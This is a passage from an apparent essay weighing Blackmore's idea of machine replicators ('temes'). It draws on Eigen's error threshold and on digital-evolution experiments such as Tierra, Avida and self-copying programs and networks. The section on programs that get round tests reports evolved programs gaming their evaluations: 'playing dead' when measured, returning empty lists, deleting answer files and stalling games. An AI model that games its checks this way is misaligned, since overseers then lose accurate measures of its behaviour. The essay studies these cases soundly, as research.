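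Sperber accepts that culture can evolve. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014), Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber distinguish three nested kinds of model. The broadest covers any population in which the frequencies of different types change over time. Selection models are a special case of these, and models with replicators are a special case of selection models. They put culture in the broadest group and say selection operates on it only in certain circumstances.

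### The error threshold

Blackmore thinks it is better to ask how faithful copying has to be than whether it is perfect. She argues that human imitation must be good enough, because culture does accumulate. But she assumes that culture accumulates because copying is accurate, which Sperber and Gabora deny. In 1971, the German chemist Manfred Eigen published work on the origin of life that offers a way to approach the question without that assumption.

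Take a message of *L* symbols, and suppose each symbol has a chance *u* of going wrong whenever something copies the message. The fraction of copies with no errors is

*Q* = (1 − *u*)^*L*

Suppose the message multiplies *s* times as fast as its rivals, and any error removes the advantage. For every copy a rival makes, the message makes *s* copies, of which *sQ* are perfect. The perfect version gains on its rivals when it is rare if *sQ* is greater than 1, but disappears if *sQ* is less than 1, even though it multiplies faster than anything else in the population.

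For example, suppose the message has 1,000 symbols and multiplies twice as fast as its rivals. With one error per thousand symbols, *Q* is about 0.37 and *sQ* is 0.74, so selection cannot keep the message. Halving the error rate raises *Q* to about 0.61 and *sQ* to 1.21, which is enough for selection to keep it. Even then, in this simple model, perfect copies settle at only (*sQ* − 1)/(*s* − 1) of the population, or about 21%. The rest are rivals and faulty copies that have lost the advantage.

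The dividing line is roughly *u* = ln(*s*)/*L*, which is one error in about 1,440 symbols for the message above. If that message had an advantage of only 10%, the limit would be about one error in 10,500 symbols. A message ten times as long with the same advantage needs an error rate ten times lower.

This helps to explain why some memes last and others don't. Hardly anyone can repeat a thousand-word story exactly, but the plot may come down to ten elements, and with *s* = 2 a ten-element message can survive an error rate of up to 6.7% per element. The tolerable error rate is higher if many errors do no harm. To apply the formula to a story, we would need to know which parts affect its spread, but this is usually unknown.

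### Where digital variation comes from

Computers copy temes far more accurately than the threshold requires. A program of a million symbols with a 10% advantage could tolerate about one error in ten million symbols, and computers do much better because they check their copies and correct or repeat the faulty ones. The objection that memes change too much in transmission does not apply to files.

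Computers have the opposite problem, because they copy too accurately to supply much variation. Suppose a computer makes one uncorrected error for every trillion symbols it copies. A million copies of the million-symbol program would contain, on average, one altered symbol in total. The altered copy would probably be worse. If the change falls in the name of a stored value, for instance, the program may look for something that doesn't exist and stop. Genes tolerate small changes better, partly because several three-letter stretches of DNA can specify the same building block of a protein. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, ordinary software lacks the smooth relation between form and success that helps selection build things.

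Researchers have designed computer languages in which random changes do less damage than in ordinary code, and programs written in them have evolved. AI weights are also less brittle than ordinary code, since slightly changing one of their billions of numbers usually makes almost no difference to what the model does. But selection can't act on a change that has no effect, and a random change that does have an effect is unlikely to be an improvement.

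Most useful variation in software has come from programmers fixing faults, adding features and adapting old code to new purposes. Blackmore argues that variation need not be random for evolution to occur, and Lewontin's conditions support her because they don't specify where variation comes from. *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (Gabora and Aerts, 2005) describes a simulation that also supports her. Its agents could invent new actions or copy a neighbour's, and better actions evolved faster when the agents used past experience to guide their inventions than when they invented at random. But if people supply the variation, the result is not a teme by Blackmore's definition, which requires machines to do the copying, varying and selecting. And if a programmer designed each improvement, selection can explain which versions spread, but it explains very little about why they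 work.

Recombination can produce variation without a designer for each part. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, whom Gabora and Aerts quote, described the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a combination of an airfoil, a light petrol engine, bicycle wheels and a propeller. The number of possible combinations rises quickly with the number of parts. There are 210 ways to choose four parts from ten, and about 3.9 million ways to choose four from a hundred. Software suits this kind of variation because programmers already write it in reusable pieces, and each piece has usually worked somewhere before. Software can also do the combining. In her 2010 chapter, Blackmore pointed to programs that recombine material at random, though she added that people still did most of the selecting. Most random combinations of working parts will fail, so something has to test them.

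AI models that rewrite text or code are the newest possible source of variation, and they fit Blackmore's definition better than programmers do. A model trained on a great deal of working code can change a program in many places without breaking it, which random errors almost never do. But a model that rewrites a text is much like Sperber's student. It may correct an odd spelling, and in the same way it may remove whatever made that version spread. Rewriting therefore supplies the variation that exact copying lacks, but it makes heredity somewhat less reliable.

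Eigen's condition shows roughly how often rewriting can lose an advantage before selection can no longer preserve it. Let *Q* now stand for the fraction of rewritten copies that keep the advantage, even if their wording has changed. A version that spreads twice as fast as its rivals can lose the advantage in just under half of its copies and still persist, while one that spreads only 10% faster can lose it in about 9%. These limits assume that a model rewrites every copy. If computers make a thousand exact copies for each one that a model rewrites, the line keeps nearly all of its heredity and still gets new variants to select from. The objection about variation therefore does not rule temes out, but whether any line of files actually evolves this way, with machines also doing the selecting, depends on the particular system.

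### If the word "replicator" goes

Blackmore could give up the word "replicator" and keep most of her first premise. In the calculation with variants A and B, A took over because it multiplied faster and its offspring were also As. It made no difference whether A was a replicator, a reproducer or a member of a Darwinian population. The worry about control doesn't depend on the word either, because a feature that leads to more copies of a file will become more common whenever later copies inherit it, even if nobody wants more copies.

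If Blackmore accepted Godfrey-Smith's approach, she would have to give up the claim that design must appear. On his approach, a population can be more or less Darwinian, so some copying, variation and selection does not guarantee that anything interesting will evolve. It would also be harder to treat "the third replicator" as a single thing that spreads across the world's computers for its own benefit, because there would be many populations of files, and selection might be shaping only some of them.

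For any of these populations, someone would need to establish which copies descend from which, how often an altered copy still works, and whether its descendants keep the alteration and spread faster because of it. A family of self-copying programs might pass this test, but a page of search results would fail because it normally has no descendants.

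## A new replicator or memes in a new medium

In 1999 Blackmore counted a song as a meme whether it came from a singer or a compact disc, even though a disc stores and copies the song differently. Her second premise therefore needs a reason to treat the information in networked computers as something other than memes. The three obvious ways to tell replicators apart are by the material that stores them, the mechanism that copies them, and whoever or whatever selects them. These criteria give different results even for familiar cases.

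### Three criteria and three different counts

In *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), the American computer scientist Leonard Adleman classifies information by where it is stored. He defines a gene as information stored in at least one molecule of DNA or RNA, a meme as information stored in at least one brain, and a "Turene", named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing, as information stored in at least one computer. These categories overlap. Hamlet's soliloquy is both a meme and a Turene, because people know it by heart and computers store the text. The smallpox genome is both a gene and a Turene, because researchers sequenced it in the early 1990s and saved the sequence on a computer.

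In the 1990s Adleman's laboratory had a machine that made DNA to order. He could type in a short sequence of the letters A, T, C and G, and the machine would add one chemical after another to a test tube until the tube held trillions of molecules with that sequence. We can compare four things: a stretch of DNA in a wild bacterium, the same stretch made by a machine like this, a poem that people recite, and the same poem in print.

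The four fall into three classes by storage medium: DNA, brains and paper. They fall into four classes by copying mechanism, because a bacterium's enzymes, a DNA machine, a reciter with a listener, and a printing press all work differently. They fall into only two by selector, because the surroundings determine which wild bacteria multiply, while people choose which DNA to order and which poems to recite or print.

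The usual division puts both pieces of DNA with the genes and both versions of the poem with the memes, and none of these counts matches it. Classifying by storage separates the two versions of the poem, and classifying by mechanism separates all four items. Classifying by selector puts the laboratory DNA with the poem. It would also put the genes of dogs and wheat there, since breeders choose which animals and plants reproduce.

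Classifying replicators by storage medium also allows too many classes. The blogger David Galbraith objected to Blackmore's *New Scientist* article, arguing that information can always move to another language or medium, so the approach leads to a "zoo of gene-like things". How finely to divide copying mechanisms is unclear. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) sorts small self-copying programs into classes by the instructions that do the copying, yet one program turned out to be a hybrid of two classes. Divisions this fine make sense in a study of how differently the programs evolve, but applied to culture they would make letterpress and photocopying separate replicators.

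Blackmore avoids these results by combining the criteria, requiring the new machinery to vary and select information as well as copy it. In an earlier text for the Cybernetics Society's *30th Annual Conference*, she had said that writing made speech last longer, printing and broadcasting produced more copies, and digitisation made the copies more accurate. Each change improves one of Dawkins's three properties, and she treated all of them as better ways to copy memes. By her combined test, the printed poem is still a meme because people write it and choose it.

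The laboratory DNA is harder to classify. A machine makes the copies, but a scientist decides what the sequence should be and whether to make more of it. If she took the sequence from a colleague's article, it fits Blackmore's definition of a meme. If she then puts the molecule into a living cell that divides, the sequence is a gene again. So the test classifies stages in the history of a piece of information, and the same information can change class from one stage to the next. Similarly, a joke that people forward is a meme, but an identical file would be a teme if programs alone passed it on, altered it and chose between versions.

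### The objections of 2009 and 2010

Hans-Cees Speel, who compared temes with laws and religions, accepted that evolution could explain culture. He pointed out that no individual can understand all the theories, models and data that already exist, and that people are born into institutions they cannot escape. He therefore saw no "fundamental 'third' layer here (yet)". Blackmore replied that institutions are still memes, which settles his question about the definition but does not refute his comparison. If memes normally escape human control, then escaping it is not evidence of a new replicator. Anyone worried about temes in particular has to identify a feature that institutions lack. One candidate is that a program may keep running after everyone has forgotten it, whereas a law has no effect once everybody stops applying it.

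Alan Winfield could see no machine equivalent of culture. He also objected that Blackmore had proposed a unit before identifying the phenomenon it was a unit of, whereas culture was familiar long before Dawkins proposed a unit for it. Blackmore replied that the equivalent of culture was whatever information machines copy, vary and select by themselves, not everything on the Internet. Her reply is consistent, but Winfield wanted a phenomenon that people could recognise without the word "teme", and she identified it by the word's definition.

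Another reader, Andrew Atkinson, asked how a transistor radio or an iPhone gets from one generation to the next. Because it does so through culture, he suggested that temes were just the phenotypes of memes, the physical things that memes build as genes build bodies. Blackmore agreed that computers could be called the phenotypes of the instructions for building them, but said that temes would be information inside the computers and would exist only once computers did all three jobs. Her reply works because human bodies are products of genes and yet copy memes. Atkinson's description still fits a radio, or any computer that only stores and copies what people choose.

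Ilya Nosyrev asked why stone axes, cars and books aren't temes too. Stone axes from one site look very alike and gradually improve, and he thought archaeologists from another planet might take them for the fossils of some animal. In his account, a toolmaker looked at an existing axe, struck a flake off his own stone, and repeated this until the two matched. The toolmaker needed to learn only two or three basic ways of striking stone, so mainly the form passed from axe to axe. Nosyrev thought "form" was the most general name for anything that replicates.

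Blackmore accepted that axes, cars, books and most computer programs have a similar status. She said the step to temes comes when one of these products becomes capable of copying with variation and selection. Her point is about the machinery that does the copying. She wasn't requiring an axe to copy itself, which genes can't do either. However much an axe's form influences how often people copy it, a person still does the copying, makes the changes and chooses which axe to copy.

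William Benzon doubted that machines had enough autonomy for temes, but he thought the automated Moon factory in a proposal NASA published in 1980 would be teeming with them. The factory would build more factories. Blackmore liked the example but doubted the proposal's assumption that people could stay in overall control. By her definitions, however, even this factory might contain no temes. If each new factory followed the same plans exactly, the plans would multiply without evolving. If engineers on Earth sent up improved plans, people would be doing the varying and selecting.

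Steven Novella was more sympathetic than most in *Memes and the Singularity*, a blog post responding to Blackmore's *New Scientist* article. Blackmore had argued that search results go to other programs, and even to viruses, with no human brain in between. Novella agreed, but he thought the cycle was incomplete without people, because they give the information its context and use. He also thought the idea's boundaries were unclear. If people merge with their machines, for example, human brains may always be part of the cycle, and it would be hard to say when the third replicator had arrived.

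But context and use are not among the conditions for evolution. A replicator can depend entirely on another species, as the genes of many plants do when the plants cannot set seed without bees. Novella's objection is stronger if people choose what gets copied, because then the information fails Blackmore's own definition. Neuroanthropology's *People, Not Memes, Are the Medium!* (2010) made this version of the objection, saying that the world's top three sites (a search engine, a social network and a video site) were popular because people used them, not because of temes. Blackmore had already granted that people still did most of the selecting, and claimed only that this was changing.

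### Seven hard cases

One reader of the 2010 essay suggested a chart showing where each replicator is found and how it evolves. Such a chart is also useful for the cases people disagree about. The last column of the chart here applies Blackmore's broader definition, which doesn't require the information to be digital.

| Case | Who or what copies | Who or what varies | Who or what selects | Do machines do all three? |
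|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed book | A press that people run | Authors, editors and translators | Publishers and readers | No |
| Forwarded joke | Phone software, when a person forwards it | People who reword it | People | No |
| Search index | Software that copies web pages into the index | Mostly the people who write the pages | Ranking software, then the person who opens a result | No |
| Ranked social feed | The platform's software, often after somebody shares a post | Mostly people, sometimes AI models | Ranking software and people together | No |
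| Automatically generated spam pages | Software | Software that recombines text | Search engines and spam filters, then whoever decides what to generate next | Only if software also makes that last decision |
| Abandoned computer worm | The worm's own code, running on the computers it has reached | Nothing, if the copies are identical | Security software and the supply of vulnerable computers | No, unless the copies vary |
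| Winfield's imitating robots | Robots that watch and re-enact movements | Errors in what the robots see and hear | The robots, by a rule their engineers wrote | Yes |

Copying that involves a search index can easily include people, even when it looks like the work of machines alone. In her 2010 essay in *How Is the Internet Changing the Way You Think?*, Blackmore describes using pages selected by software in her own text, which other sites may then copy. Google also scans books, and their pages reach students and bloggers who may copy them again. She is right that nobody can trace where all the fragments have gone. She concludes that more and more of the copying, varying and selecting happens outside human brains. But she, the students and the bloggers are all part of the chains she describes, and most of the variation she mentions comes from them.

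The ranked feed is a difficult case because people and software together select what spreads. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes recommender systems as reshaping the social networks through which culture passes, and says that people in turn select among the algorithms. Suppose the software shows one post to 1,000 people, of whom 2% share it, and another to 3,000 people, of whom 1% share it. The second post gets 30 shares and the first gets 20, although the second post's viewers are half as likely to share it, because the software showed it to three times as many people. If the software did so because earlier viewers had watched the post for longer, then people were also partly responsible for its wider reach.

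So there is often no single answer to who does the selecting, and Blackmore doesn't specify in her definitions how much human influence would disqualify a teme. If any influence did, almost nothing on the Internet would count, not even what a ranking program learned from people's clicks. If influence on the ranking rule didn't matter, a feed full of posts written by AI models would come close to qualifying even while people were still reading and sharing them.

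Spam pages are a better candidate than either. Nosyrev pointed out in his reply to Blackmore that some irrelevant documents reach the top of search results because they have the structure and keywords that search engines reward. The software is then favouring features that no reader wants. A person is most likely to be involved in the step from one generation to the next. If the spammer looks at which pages did well and changes the template accordingly, he is choosing which pages shape the next batch. If a program uses the successful pages as material for the next batch, machines are doing all three jobs.

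A computer worm, by contrast, copies itself without anyone's help. Some worms persist while others die out, but if a person wrote each worm and all of its copies are identical, selection operates only among human designs. Novella asked whether computer viruses could be said to evolve separately from human brains without AI. That depends on whether they change in ways that later copies inherit, not on how far they spread.

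That leaves the robots as the only clear case, though it is a little odd that the clearest example of a teme is a movement rather than a digital file. The robots are a small laboratory model, and their behaviours end when the experiment does. Engineers built them to imitate, wrote the rule by which they choose, and kept them charged. Even so, the robots show that machines can copy, vary and select the same information.

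### One class with several hosts

Some writers prefer fewer classes. Adleman groups genes, memes and Turenes together as "prenes", from "primary" and "genes". He loosely defines a prene as a basic unit of information that physical things can store. A copy is any object that stores it, and a prene is extinct when no copies remain, as has happened to some of Shakespeare's plays. Since a prene can move from a molecule to a computer and back, he thinks biologists who follow only the molecules can miss something important. For example, destroying every remaining sample of the smallpox virus would not make its genome extinct.

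The single class also lets Adleman use the same reasoning for bees and soldiers. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder loses one copy of each of her genes but protects the queen, who can make many more. He argues that a soldier who dies for his country loses one copy of his beliefs but protects other people who hold them and can teach them. He thinks genes explain this badly, since in some civil wars the soldier is no more closely related to his own side than to the enemy. The argument is ingenious, but it needs evidence that such beliefs spread because soldiers die for them. Conscription and loyalty to friends could also explain the soldier's sacrifice.

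The category of prenes is too broad, because almost any information in a computer counts. Adleman proposes that all prenes struggle to avoid extinction, but a random number that nobody looks at is also a prene, and nothing about it affects whether it gets copied. Dawkins avoided this problem by distinguishing active replicators, whose properties affect their chances of being copied, from passive ones. Without a similar restriction, classifying a file as a prene does very little to predict whether it will evolve.

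In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) keep the word "meme" but argue that memes can now exist in machines too. For most of human history, they argue, memes could exist only in human minds and social institutions, so memes had to suit human abilities and interests. Large language models, AI models that produce text, can now copy and recombine memes cheaply and quickly. Solé and colleagues therefore expect memes to move back and forth between people and machines, and to take forms that match human interests less closely.

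They outline a model in which people and language models form one population. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of everything this population produces that consists of meme *i*, such as a particular phrase. Its rate of change is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ⱼᵢ

The first term describes selection, where *f*ᵢ is how readily the meme spreads and *f̄* is the average for all memes. A phrase with a 10% share and an advantage of 0.05 per week would gain half a percentage point a week from selection. The other two terms describe mutation. They add the share gained when other memes change into this one and subtract the share lost when this one changes into others.

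Solé and colleagues assume that language models' memories change more slowly than people's. They give each a level of exposure to every meme, which moves towards the meme's current frequency at a rate *α* that is larger for people. Suppose *α* is 0.1 per week for people and 0.01 for language models. If a phrase almost disappears from use, after 20 weeks people's exposure to it has fallen to about 14% of its earlier level, while the language models' exposure is still at 82%. In their model, greater exposure makes a meme turn into similar ones faster, so the remaining uses of an old phrase keep producing variants for longer than they would among people alone.

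Solé and colleagues give no values for these quantities and don't test the equations against data. Still, the equations represent machine copying without a third replicator, by treating a language model as a second kind of host with a longer memory. They would also cover the case Blackmore cares about, in which a meme circulates only among machines, if one set the number of human hosts to zero.

Other researchers describe AI's effect on culture without using Blackmore's terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents two such accounts as parts of a single picture of AI as a new force in cultural evolution. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and their co-authors regard large models as a cultural and social technology, like the printing press, markets and bureaucracies, because the models summarise and reorganise what people have made. Brinkmann and colleagues argue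 that machines are changing variation, transmission and selection all at once. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues more narrowly that machine-made text is one more source of variation in language, from which people and institutions then select. In the table's terms, this is a system in which machines do one or two of the jobs, and it doesn't need a new replicator.

### Whether anything testable depends on the choice

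The consequences come from the facts used to classify a file, and the label alone doesn't predict anything. For example, the smallpox genome would survive the destruction of every sample because computers hold the sequence, and we can know this without the word "Turene". But each of the three jobs raises questions that an experiment could answer.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and their colleagues, used a cultural transmission experiment and a simulation to study when people keep a problem-solving strategy that a machine has discovered. It found that people can understand such strategies, pass them on and preserve them if certain conditions are met, including that the strategy isn't too hard to teach and that people can recognise its advantage. The machine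 produced the new variant, but people copied and selected it, so on Blackmore's definition the strategy was a meme. Like other memes, it would disappear from the human population if nobody could learn it, however good it was.

A test of selection would look at which features build up over many generations of copies. If people are doing the selecting, files should become funnier, more useful or more upsetting to people. If software is doing it, files should acquire whatever features the software responds to, including ones that readers dislike or never see. One could start with two identical populations of generated pages. Human readers would influence which pages provide material for the next batch in the first population, and a program would choose them in the second. If the second population kept getting better at being copied in ways that did nothing for readers, it would be a small example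 of what Blackmore predicted. Someone who called those pages memes would expect the same result if they knew that a program was choosing.

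## Programs that evolve inside computers

Biologists and computer scientists have run experiments in which programs copy themselves, change and compete without anyone choosing which ones survive. The best-known early example is Tierra, which Thomas Ray created at the University of Delaware.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) said he wanted to create life in a computer rather than simulate it. In most simulations of evolution at the time, a central program scored the candidates and copied the best ones. Ray thought this could never be as creative as natural selection, because the programmer had already decided what counted as success. In his system, Tierra, programs have to copy themselves, and those that copy faster or last longer become more common.

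Ray wrote a virtual computer, a program that behaves like a computer with its own machine language. Its memory held about 60,000 instructions. He then put in a single program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. When the ancestor runs, it finds the markers at its beginning and end and calculates its length from their positions. It requests a free block of memory of that length and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. A "divide" instruction then sets the copy running as a separate program, and the original starts on another copy. The ancestor can do nothing else, and Ray originally wrote it only to test his software.

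Variation comes from random errors made by the virtual computer. It flips one bit (a 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse) for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's copies contain such an error. It also flips bits elsewhere in memory and occasionally carries out an instruction slightly wrongly. The copying errors are well within Eigen's limit. If they were the only errors, the ancestor would need to spread just 3% to 8% faster than its mutants to persist.

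Programs compete because memory and processing time are limited. The virtual computer runs each program for a short turn. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 copies of the ancestor and their unfinished offspring fill 80% of the memory, and a routine called the "reaper" begins to remove programs. New programs join the back of a queue, and the reaper removes the one at the front. Programs that make errors move forward, so the reaper tends to remove badly flawed ones early.

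Machines therefore do all three of the jobs in Blackmore's definition. Ray wrote the rules, as Winfield's engineers did for their robots, and he could favour small or large programs by changing how he shared out processing time. But he didn't pick which programs to copy. The programs are also digital, so they count as temes under both of Blackmore's definitions. In 2014 she still did not know whether any such information existed, although Ray had published an example in 1991. His programs, however, existed only inside one piece of software.

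### Parasites and resistant hosts

The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes what happens when a single flipped bit turns the first marker into the second. The program stops measuring itself too soon, gets a length of 45 instead of 80, and copies only its first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine.

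The short offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets any program run a neighbour's instructions, though not overwrite them. When the short program calls for a copying routine, the system searches the surrounding memory for the right marker, usually within 200 to 400 instructions. If a neighbour has that marker, the short program uses the neighbour's routine to copy itself. Ray called these programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run. They did not damage their hosts directly, but they competed strongly for memory because they had little more than half as much to copy.

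Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, the parasite made a few copies and then died out, though it could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor. In freely evolving populations, the 79-instruction programs dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Occasionally, parasites of 51 instructions managed to invade. Ray tested one against a resistant host and the two coexisted, but fourteen other programs of the same length could not invade.

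Later, some full-length programs evolved a way to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite's processing time went into copying the host, which drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only beside similar programs, followed by programs of 27 instructions that exploited them. The whole sequence took about a billion steps.

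The University of Delaware's Messenger quoted Ray as saying he had no idea Tierra would produce all these types. The parasites fit Blackmore's premise about selfish replicators well, since they spread without being useful to Ray or to the programs around them. They also show that a selfish replicator doesn't necessarily take over, because a parasite needs hosts, and the hosts were evolving too.

### Avida and the reward table

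Avida is a later system in which programs also copy themselves with random errors, but the experimenter can reward them for doing calculations. A rewarded program runs faster and so copies itself sooner.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution builds something complicated. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not calculate. They rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions on one or two 32-bit strings, but only if every bit of the output was correct. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The language had only one logic instruction, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, plus other instructions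 to move data. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The simpler functions had to earn rewards too, because otherwise selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could later develop. But no particular simpler function was essential. The researchers withdrew the rewards for one or two of them in 36 different combinations, running ten populations for each, and EQU still evolved in at least one population for every combination.

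They also traced the full ancestry of one program that could perform EQU. Of its 60 instructions, 35 were necessary for the function, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled one of the simpler functions and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, the program could no longer perform EQU.

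This is much better evidence than Tierra's that selection inside a computer can build complex abilities as well as more efficient copying. But people had supplied the graded rewards, and EQU never evolved without them. Blackmore's claim that design must appear therefore holds only if the environment also happens to reward the intermediate steps.

### Programs that get round the test

An experimenter who sets the rewards still may not get what she wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which evolving programs surprised the researchers, often by passing a test in a way nobody had intended.

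One of these cases comes from Charles Ofria, who was using Avida to study how programs cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster, which would have confused his results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test, and some had evolved to stop copying when they received them, which the paper describes as "playing dead". The test deleted the faster mutants that kept copying during measurement and left those that stopped, so this behavior could evolve without the programs understanding the test.

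Ofria then varied the inputs so that the test resembled the normal environment. Programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

In other cases, researchers used evolution to repair faulty software, and the variants that passed more tests had more offspring. To fix a program that sorted numbers, one team tested whether its output was in order. A variant evolved that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. Another test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, after which the test gave perfect scores to that variant and to the other programs.

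Similar results can occur without any score. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, evolved small neural networks that played Atari games. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, the same kind as an AI model's weights. The simulator copied the networks, and those that survived longer left more copies. In *Pong*, a network died if it lost a point. The population evolved a paddle position that kept the ball going back and forth along the same path forever, so nobody won. In *Space Invaders*, where clearing the screen ended the game, the networks shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire.

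Lehman and colleagues chose striking cases from 90 submissions, so the collection does not show how often such cases occur. But they give reason to doubt that whoever sets the standard of success controls the result, because selection acts on whatever the test actually measures. In most of these cases the researchers regained control by correcting the test or the simulator, but they had to notice the problem first, and Ofria's first correction was not enough.

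### Copying programs from random code

People wrote the ancestor programs in Tierra and Avida. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether self-copying programs could arise without a human-written ancestor. The researchers started with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. A byte has 256 possible values, and in the language they used most, ten of those values were instructions and nearly all the others did nothing. In each round, the system joined programs into random pairs, ran each pair as a single 128-byte program, and separated them again. Some instructions copied a byte from one place to another, so running a pair could overwrite parts of either program. The researchers didn't score the programs or reward copying.

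The researchers ran this experiment 1,000 times. In 40% of the runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds. In another 1,000 runs, stopped after 128 rounds, this happened only three times, so the copiers had rarely been there from the start. Even when the researchers added a working copier by hand, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs, since the programs it met could damage it before it multiplied. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation. They concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

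The same Google team has since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a direct test for whether a program copies itself, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. In the original set-up, the first copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Generating random programs one after another took 29 million. But when the researchers made about half of the random bytes instructions, it took only 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way of finding copiers, at least in this system. It is still necessary for them to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite. (Searching at random for self-copying programs is an older idea. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had found some that way in the programming language Lisp.)

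A copier can arise by chance only if it can be short enough. The 2024 study also tested SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. None appeared in billions of executions, and none appeared in a modified version of the language where 25 bytes were enough. A particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Many different sequences might work, but there would have to be an enormous number of them for one to be likely to appear. When the researchers inserted a copier by hand, it often took over quickly.

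These experiments are more relevant to the origin of life than to temes. A self-copying program doesn't have to arise by chance on an ordinary computer, because people have been writing worms and viruses for decades.

### Neural networks that copy themselves

In Tierra and Avida, the system supplies most of the copying errors at a rate the experimenter sets. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) describes networks that make the errors themselves. Each network has a 100-bit genotype, which encodes the part of its source code that describes its layers and some training settings. In every generation, the system trains each network from scratch to recognise handwritten digits and to reproduce 100-bit strings. The network then copies its own genotype, and any mistakes are mutations. Networks that recognise digits better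 have more offspring.

Shvartzman and Ram evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. The networks adapted to the task, and lineages with different useful mutations competed. The mutation rate also evolved, because one inherited setting determines how much of a network's training goes into copying accurately.

The system discards each network's weights and trains every new network from scratch, so reproduction here is quite unlike copying a finished AI model from one computer to another. The researchers chose the digit task, and the simulator calculated each network's expected number of offspring. People decided what counted as success, much as in Avida, but did not select individual networks.

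In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) gave his programs no external task. Each program trains a neural network to write out the program's own code. When the network succeeds, the program saves two slightly altered copies and starts them running. At most 16 programs could run at once. When a new one would exceed that limit, a supervising program shut down the oldest, so slow programs could be shut down before they reproduced. The average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds for the first programs to 41 seconds after 500 programs. Only a few settings could change, such as the number of neurons and the size of the adjustments during training. The programs became faster, but Schmidgall says the basic nature of what they did stayed the same.

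### Where the novelty levels off

Tierra's longest runs suggest some limit to its evolution, which Ray described as open-ended. For between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, most programs had between 80 and 90 instructions. Then, within a million or two steps, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. The most common length kept changing, sometimes chaotically, but these populations never shifted to substantially larger programs in runs of up to 2.86 billion steps. Ray once got programs of more than 23,000 instructions by favouring large ones, though a longer program doesn't necessarily do anything new. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's dynamics interesting but limited.

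The runs were short by modern standards. At the speed Ray reported in 1991 for the larger computers he used, 2.86 billion steps would take about two days. In one of the 2024 experiments, computers executed about 3 billion instructions per second, though the comparison is rough because the two systems' instructions are not equivalent. Effective copiers appeared in that experiment after roughly a minute and kept changing, but they tended to stay broadly similar. Faster computers alone do not seem to have produced a steady supply of new kinds of program.

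One plausible reason is that these worlds offer little to adapt to. In Avida, a program that performs all nine functions has no more rewards to collect and can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. In Tierra, nearly everything new in a program's environment comes from other programs. The Internet is far larger and more varied, and people keep changing it, so a plateau in a memory of 60,000 instructions is weak evidence that evolution would level off online.

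### What the experimenters had to build in

The other obstacle to evolution on ordinary computers, as Ray recognised, is that random changes easily break real machine code. He gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions, a set similar in size to the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. Tierra's programs, like Avida's, locate code by matching patterns rather than by using exact addresses, which random changes would ruin. In *Computational Life*, most byte values do nothing, so a random change rarely stops a program completely. Shvartzman and Ram trained a separate network to translate genotypes into source code in a way that tolerates errors, and they expected the vast majority of mutants to fail immediately without it.

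The programs also depend on a host. Ray chose a virtual computer partly because he worried that evolution in real machine code might produce viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. To the real computer, Tierra's programs are only data, and Ray compared their danger to that of a word processor's text file. Their copying instructions work only in Tierra's memory, and closing Tierra stops every program in it.

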